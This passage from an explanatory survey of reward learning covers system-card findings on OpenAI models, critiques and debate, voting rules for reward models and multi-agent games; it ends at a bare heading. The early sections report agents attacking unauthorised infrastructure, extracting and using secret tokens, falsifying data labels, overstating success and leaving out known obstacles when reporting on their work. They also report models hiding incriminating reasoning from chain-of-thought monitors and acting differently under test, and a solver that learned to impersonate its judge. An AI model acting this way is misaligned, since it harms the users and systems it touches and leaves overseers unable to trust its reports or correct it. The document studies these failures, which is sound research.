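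The hacking task is the clearest test of reward hacking. The agent must break into an assigned system and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. OpenAI chose extremely hard problems and hid another flag in surrounding infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. An agent that aims only to pass the check can take the easier flag. Sol attacked the forbidden infrastructure in more than half its attempts, while Astra never did and solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says Astra's training included no such planted flags, so the result is some evidence that general penalties for cheating carried over to a new situation.

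For the coding comparison, OpenAI used 54,218 past tasks on which its employees had used Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra and Sol each generate the next turn, while another language model simulated the responses of software tools. A monitoring model then rated the behaviour, raising a serious flag if a reasonable user would probably not have expected an action and would strongly object to it. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Less serious flags, for behaviour such as overstating success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Flags for reward hacking became less common, but those for searching for credentials became more common.

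Part of the improvement could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. The monitor judged the models by their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra also showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this filter would miss any awareness that the models didn't write down.

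Outside evaluators found problems that OpenAI's planted-flag test had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to slip harmful code into a simulated open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra may have attacked partly because it thought the targets were simulated, and AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

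Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. But Astra showed awareness of being tested in at least 41% of the samples in Apollo's evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

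### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the plan and gave no new date (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or reporting its work.

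According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in another respect by becoming less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions. A reward for finishing tasks could create this conflict, because an agent that works around an obstacle finishes more often than one that stops to ask. But OpenAI had not identified the cause of the regression and said it would investigate.

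These reports show that a newer model can be more capable but less aligned by its developer's own measures, though they give no failure rates to show how far the model fell short. They also show that a developer can stop a release because of test results. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had overridden its testers' doubts because other results were good.

The problem with reporting continued in the next release. According to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two later models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

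### Separating the effect of the reward

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products. They choose the tests, decide what to publish and often use their own models as graders. Outside evaluators help, but they may have little time. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought for only two of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer-term access for Apollo and three other organisations, which are to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company.

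Even accurate figures wouldn't show how much the reward contributed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the initial training text to the grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained it on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec. Comparing Astra with Sol measures the combined effect of all the differences between them. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models with and without human feedback started from the same imitation training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes further protections in everyday use, such as monitoring and sandboxing (running agents in isolated environments), so a low rate of incidents among users could reflect those protections as much as the trained model.

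A developer could measure the effect of one reward by training two copies of the same model, one with the reward and one without. OpenAI says it often tests small changes to training separately before combining them. But each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, so separate tests can miss faults that appear only in combination. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 training runs.

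## Models that help people judge other models

Several of the failures described so far began when people couldn't tell good work from bad. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, for instance, training made wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. Another model might help the judges by summarising the work or pointing out its mistakes. The 2018 proposal for reward modelling relied on such help for its most ambitious tasks, and researchers have since tested whether the help improves people's judgement.

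### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues wanted to extend reward modelling to work that unaided people can't evaluate, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. In their method, recursive reward modelling, each agent helps the user evaluate the next:

1. The user trains a first agent, $A_1$, by ordinary reward modelling. Its task is to help evaluate a second agent's work, and it must be simple enough for the user to judge alone.
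2. The user trains $A_2$ in the same way, but judges its work with help from $A_1$.
3. $A_2$ then helps the user judge $A_3$, and so on.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can also judge how well the helpers do them. The user then rates the novel using the helpers' reports.

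The method assumes that judging is easier than doing, as with the round trip through a network. In logical notation, ordinary reward modelling resembles $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$: the agent looks for a behaviour $x$, and the user checks whether it meets the condition $\varphi$. With one helper, the problem becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

Now $x$ has to work against every possible response $y$, as a winning move in chess has to work against every reply. The user examines only the strongest reply the helper can find. Each further agent adds another such step, so a long enough chain could in principle deal with very complex problems.

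The comparison assumes that the user checks $\varphi$ without error and that the helper finds the strongest reply. Anyone can check a round trip by ticking off the points, but there is no such procedure for a novel. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether help improves human judgement.

### Critiques of summaries and code

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write short critiques of summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

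Some of the extra flaws might have been false alarms that labellers accepted too readily. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries considered about the same share of the criticisms valid with help and without (71% and 73%). Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task based on comparisons, the usual data for reward models, but found it harder to work with. Their main result is therefore about finding flaws, and it doesn't establish that help also improves comparisons.

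OpenAI later applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT, much like the first agent in a recursive chain. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, recorded them, and rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it reported non-existent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false reports.

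McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic, because people reviewed only the answers it had flagged, but it did find errors in real training data.

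Neither team trained a new policy on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. A policy could learn to exploit these biases too.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A person who reads a single critique may not know whether to believe it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong.

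Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in early results, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text, so part of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used hidden texts and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

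In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden texts. Their experiments with people had 507 participants. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic. The models in this table had no beliefs written into their instructions.

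| Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Guessing would give 50%, so debate took people from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. Part of the gain may be due to the debate group's low starting point. Another group started at 52% and reached 63% after reading a debate, but that gain was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. With people's votes combined and weighted by their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. About a third of the combined verdicts were still wrong, which would make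 them a very noisy source of reward.

People with false beliefs may also benefit least. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7 points for sceptical judges.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results with model judges. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. They scored judges by averaging their accuracy on correct and incorrect answers. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at spotting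 wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less of their own checking once they could read a critic's view. With only five pairings, this explanation is still tentative. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

### Training against a critic

Apart from the self-play study, these experiments tested judges on arguments from models that weren't learning from the judge's verdicts. During training, a policy has many chances to find its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same policy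 also played a critic, which criticised the solution before the judge decided. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments impersonating the judge, and late in training nearly all its solutions contained some form of impersonation. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

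However, the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then helped the judge and improved the solver's accuracy. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver also became more accurate in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. So training with a critic can reduce reward hacking, but so far this has been shown only on problems with definite answers and with careful limits on the critic.

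### Several evaluators, one policy

Developers can also combine models' scores instead of having the models argue. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with a team of evaluators, which they call a collaborative reward model. Its main score is a weighted sum that rewards a correct answer, similarity to a reference answer, the right format and clear steps, and penalises repetition. Some of these parts are simple checks, so the team is less like a panel of independent judges than its name suggests.

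Yang and colleagues trained a language model with about 500 million parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 19.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 22.2% with two evaluators, 22.9% with three and 29.9% with four. The fourth evaluator also supplied synthetic examples and outside knowledge, so better training material may explain the largest gain. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the four-evaluator version scored 0.610, compared with 0.659 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The results don't establish that adding evaluators generally improves the reward.

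Yang and colleagues call their evaluators agents, but only one policy does the user's work, and the evaluators affect the outcome only through the reward it receives. Aligning several acting agents is a different problem, because each agent's actions change the situation the others face, and someone has to work out how much each contributed to a shared result. Judging one agent's work better doesn't solve that problem. The solver and critic in Kenton and colleagues' paper do form a small game, since each one's best strategy depends on the other's. But the designers made them opponents on purpose, and the user needs only the solution.

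### Gaps, shared blind spots and agreement

Dividing an evaluation into parts can leave something out. If the reports on an agent's novel cover plot, grammar, characters and prose but not originality, the agent could earn top ratings by reworking an existing book. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. This works only for omissions that the second agent recognises. They also suggest judging the list by real-world outcomes, which could reveal omissions nobody thought of but is slow where effects take years to appear.

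Evaluators can share the policy's blind spots. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 20% of serious flaws. All three miss the same flaw 0.8% of the time if their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if their blind spots are identical. A critic and a policy trained from the same model are closer to the second case.

The usual reply is to use different models, and Carro and colleagues found some support for this in panels of seven model judges. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different beliefs written into their instructions, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be chance. In panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often (16.5%) than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs (8.6%). In the mixed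 panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer less often (11.1%) than those who were wrong corrected theirs (27.8%). But the mixed panels also had varied personas and started out more accurate, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

An evaluator may also recognise a flaw and not report it. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could detect flaws that they didn't put into words, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Worse, an evaluator could side with the policy. One response is to give the two opposed rewards, as Kenton and colleagues did, so that the critic loses reward when it lets a wrong answer pass. Their critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and early versions of the game that allowed draws did no better than having no critic. However, the critic also learned to attack correct solutions, even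 when it was instructed to confirm them.

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. They describe this as a relatively mild test and did not test a model that had learned to mislead. Inserting known errors, as McAleese and colleagues did, lets developers measure how many an evaluator fails to report, although the evaluator could behave differently if it recognised the test.

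### Whether errors accumulate

In a recursive chain, one agent's mistakes can mislead the user while training the next. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow or die out. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let $e_k$ be the error rate of agent $k$, $a$ the new errors at each stage, and $b$ the number of errors in the next agent that each existing error causes:

$$e_k=a+b\,e_{k-1}$$

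Suppose the first agent has an error rate of 2%, and each later agent's error rate is 2% plus $b$ times the previous agent's. If $b=0.5$, the error rate never exceeds 4%, however long the chain. If $b=1.5$, it exceeds 26% by the fifth agent. Leike and colleagues suggest limiting errors with ensembles of agents, or with agents trained to look for mistakes and counteract them. They argue that if errors stay bounded at every step, one could show that the whole chain is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction.

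How many errors get through depends partly on the user. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people are hard to help when they can see the output of an AI system that is usually but not always right. However, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, reports that reviewers sometimes relied too much on an AI assistant but caught most of its mistakes and were generally more accurate than the assistant alone.

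Both studies involve only one stage of help. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know whether critiques can make the recursive method work. To measure $b$, researchers would need at least two stages, so that they could plant known errors in the first helper and count how many more errors the next agent makes.

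## One reward model for many people

Critics and debates can help judges notice mistakes, but they can't settle a disagreement between people who want different things. Leike and colleagues set that problem aside in 2018, but InstructGPT's single reward model already had to fit labellers who often disagreed. The usual method treats such disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If people's preferences actually differ, fitting the reward model amounts to a vote, and developers may not realise which voting rule they are using.

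### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a pain in their knee. Response A gives a direct answer, B lists possible causes, and C recommends seeing a doctor. The raters belong to three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B (groups 1 and 3), two-thirds prefer B to C (groups 1 and 2), and two-thirds prefer C to A (groups 2 and 3). To match these majorities, a single reward would need $r_A>r_B>r_C>r_A$, which is impossible. Each rater is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we pool their choices. As with the cycle described earlier, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score.

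Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, has dealt with such cycles for a long time. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Every usable rule therefore gives something up, and different rules can pick different winners. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate this with 23 voters:

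| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and elects A. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and elects B.

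### Which voting rule a reward model uses

The standard method uses the Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved for data with "hidden context". This is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In this setting, a response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses:

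$$\text{Borda}(y)=\text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \text{ preferred to } y')$$

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate. At the best fit, no small change to a single response's score reduces the loss, which is true only when the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher actual win rate must also have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each response independently.

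The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. It can also override a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each, because it wastes their time, and makes the other 20% better off by 10 units each. Including it benefits users by 1.2 units on average. But 80% of raters prefer the response without it, so that response gets a reward that is higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of leaving the information out by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

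Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average benefit using comparisons pooled from many people, even with unlimited data. One person's occasional errors may show how much they care, but in pooled data an 80–20 split could come from a mild preference that everyone shares or from two groups with strong, opposing preferences.

The result also depends on which responses developers compare. Suppose 52% of raters prefer A to B. Developers then add B′, a clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A's average win rate is still 52%, but B now wins 48% of comparisons with A and all of those with B′, an average of 74%. B therefore gets the higher reward, although most raters prefer A. Language models often produce near-copies like this. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others,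 but designers then have to decide how similar responses must be to count as close.

Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. Nine of the 23 voters rank B first and C second. If two of them falsely put C last, B wins with 24 points to C's 23 and A's 22. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of dishonesty.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count. The same parameters score every response, so fitting one comparison affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model computing a weighted sum of fixed features can score response A below response B even if every rater prefers A.

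### Keeping track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that raters may be applying different standards. They tested this on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labeling for the model which type each comparison was. In one version, the response explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone.

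They also tried scoring each response at the first percentile of its distribution. They tested this on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

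These figures measure the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them. The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring, which gives lower scores to responses that raters disagree about. This helps when the disagreement is about harm, but it could also suppress information that a minority badly needs.

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) then trains one policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group:

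$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. Suppose response X scores 0.9 with a group that makes up 80% of users and 0.2 with the other 20%, while Y scores 0.6 with both groups. X has the higher average, 0.76 to 0.6, but Y ranks higher under the worst-off rule because its lowest group score is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for X.

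The rule requires scores that are comparable between groups, but reward scores have no natural zero. If we add 0.5 to every score in the minority's reward model, X's lowest score becomes 0.7 while Y's is still 0.6, so the rule chooses X. Designers have to fix the zero and the scale by some other means. They also have to decide who counts as a group, and a small group with extreme preferences could determine the policy for everyone. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

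Developers can also estimate a separate reward for each person from a few comparisons, so that people don't have to compromise on matters that affect only them. But Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, divided the judgement into 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and empathy, instead of dividing people into groups. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the comparisons for each principle, and Williams combined the resulting scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum and the worst score. Crowdworkers preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way by a large margin over one trained on a single preference model. But with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the advantage shrank as models grew, and the study tested no model larger than 7 billion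 parameters.

Williams found no measurable difference between the combining rules. This suggests that the principles seldom conflicted enough in these tests for the rule to matter, but it is weak evidence about groups of people who want opposite things. When Williams fitted the weights to human preferences, the score for avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight because people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. This problem was visible because each principle was scored separately. A developer can correct such a weight without collecting new labels, but has to justify overruling the raters.

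### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately. In one proposal, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, an explicit rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, a model learns to predict a rater's scores from the rater's characteristics, and developers then simulate a representative population and combine its predicted scores. The jury method needs several raters per prompt, and the accuracy of the simulation depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Conitzer and colleagues report no experiments with either method.

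Collecting more comparisons from each rater would give developers more ways to combine raters' preferences. If each person compares responses A and B once and the result is 50–50, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. Asking each person a second, related question helps distinguish these cases, because only people with strong preferences answer consistently. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild assumptions, to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then, for instance, favour broad approval over a higher average. Most RLHF data sets pool raters anonymously, which discards this information.

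### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without individual scores. Their preference model takes two responses at once and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one to the other. It can represent a cycle because it makes a separate prediction for each pair. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

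$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ preferred to }\pi')$$

In the formula, two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. Both players using $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium. The opponent exists only during training, as another version of the same policy, such as a mixture of the current and starting policies. Users get one assistant, whose responses no other policy can beat more than half the time.

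With the three equal groups, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. With the 23 voters, it gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. A rival that always answered C would gain nothing. It beats A by seven votes and loses to B by three, but B comes up more often, so the two cancel out. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a divided population better than a single answer does. However, chance then decides which group's favourite an individual user gets.

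Nash learning doesn't protect minorities with strong preferences, because it also uses only how many people prefer each response, not how strongly they prefer it. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the unpenalised policy always gives that response, so the college chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant.

Nash learning does limit the worst case. Suppose each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by a Bradley–Terry formula in which a number $\eta$ multiplies the reward gap. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) divides the best possible average reward by the average reward a method achieves in the worst case. For large $\eta$, this ratio is about $\eta/2$ for Nash learning, and no method that uses one comparison per person can improve on it. Halpern and colleagues give a ratio of at least about $\eta$ for ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty. At $\eta=20$,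 people choose an option with 0.1 more reward 88% of the time. In the worst case, Nash learning could then achieve about a tenth of the best possible average reward, and RLHF a twentieth or less. Typical losses may be much smaller.

The experimental evidence is modest. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries. PaLM 2 preferred their best version to an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but preferred a version trained purely against itself only 48.9% of the time. They say the experiment doesn't show that either method is better, partly because the two relied on different learned models. More recent work, such as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), builds on the same game.

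### Training by negotiation

A newer approach trains a model to reconcile opposing values in conversation. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants to minimise costs and one that wants to maximise quality. A 14-billion-parameter model negotiated with a frozen copy of itself for up to seven rounds. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two had agreed and scored the final proposal from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Negotiations that ended without agreement scored zero.

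In one test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality, and the other wants to free the innocent person. The trained model proposed guiding the client to confess voluntarily to the authorities.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared this model with the original and with one trained for the same objective without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged the answers, and the table shows how often it preferred the first model in each pair.

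| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation v. original | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| No negotiation v. original | 41.8% | 68.7% |
| Negotiation v. no negotiation | 72.8% | 40.4% |

Training for a shared objective without negotiation made the model worse at resolving conflicts. Adding negotiation reversed this but reduced performance somewhat on open-ended questions. But each model did best on questions like those it was trained on, so the dilemmas and personas used in training may have produced the improvement, rather than the conversation itself. Anantaprayoon and colleagues ran no experiment to separate these effects.

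The reward also didn't measure how well the final proposal served each side. The models reached agreement faster after training, but Anantaprayoon and colleagues point out that this could mean they compromised too early. No people took part as negotiators or judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with these values would accept the proposals.

### When each person has their own agent

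Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant. If people disagree strongly, they can split up and eat in different places. Likewise, different people could have different AI systems, so the three groups asking about knee pain could each get the answer they like best.

This works only while one person's choice doesn't affect the others. Suppose three flatmates have the same cyclic preferences about how to spend a shared budget, and each sends an assistant to settle it. Even if each assistant has learned its user's wishes perfectly, the users still want different things, and none of the reward models contains a rule for choosing between them. The result depends on how the assistants bargain, including which one makes the first offer and which can wait longer. Conitzer and colleagues warn that agents with different goals may come into conflict, and suggest avoiding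 competing goals where possible or designing the agents to make conflict less likely.

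## What theory says about several agents with learned rewards

Developers could train the flatmates' assistants by multi-agent RLHF, which means learning rewards for several interacting agents from preferences and training their policies on those rewards. Few theorems about it exist so far, and they extend much of the single-agent theory to several agents. But accurate rewards determine less about the outcome with several agents than with one.

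### Markov games and the Nash gap

In each situation $s$ of a Markov game, every agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$. Their combined choice, the joint action $a$, determines every agent's reward $r_i(s,a)$ and the probabilities of the next situation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) began the theoretical study of this problem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their set-up, each comparison is between two complete runs of all the agents, with one label per agent. The probability of each label follows the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to that agent's total reward in each run, so the learner fits one reward function per agent in the usual way.

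The harder question is what to do with the rewards. Let $V_i^{\pi}$ be agent $i$'s average total reward when all the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. Let $V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ be the most it could earn by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The Nash gap adds up what each agent could gain by changing alone:

$$\text{Nash gap}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\Big]$$

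No term is negative, and the gap is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium.

### A pricing game with perfect reward models

Suppose two shops each use an agent to set a price, either high or low, and each agent has learned its owner's preferences perfectly.

| Prices | Reward for A | Reward for B | Sum | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A low, B high | 15 | 2 | 17 | 3 |
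| A high, B low | 2 | 15 | 17 | 3 |
| Both low | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Shop A earns more with a low price whatever B charges (15 instead of 10 if B's price is high, 5 instead of 2 if it is low), and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge low prices. Both owners would be better off if both prices were high, and under the Bradley–Terry formula each would choose that outcome over both prices being low in more than 99% of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward models are already correct.

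A developer who controlled both agents could instead train them on the sum of their rewards, and they would then charge high prices. High prices benefit the owners but harm the buyers, who were not asked for feedback. Suppose that, compared with high prices at both shops, buyers gain 4 when one shop charges a low price and 12 when both do. Adding these gains to the owners' rewards gives totals of 20 for two high prices, 21 for one of each and 22 for two low prices, so two low prices are best. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would not settle whether the developer should count the buyers.

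Accurate rewards may also not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose the shops set prices every day, the agents can see past prices, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each agent charges the high price until either charges the low one, then charges the low price forever. Keeping the high price is worth $10/(1-0.9)=100$ to each shop. Undercutting earns 15 today and 5 on every later day, which is worth $15+0.9\times 50=60$, so neither agent gains by undercutting. Charging the low price every day, which is worth 50, is also an equilibrium. Both equilibria have a Nash gap of zero, so the agents' starting policies and training details may determine which one they reach.

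### Data on what nobody does in equilibrium

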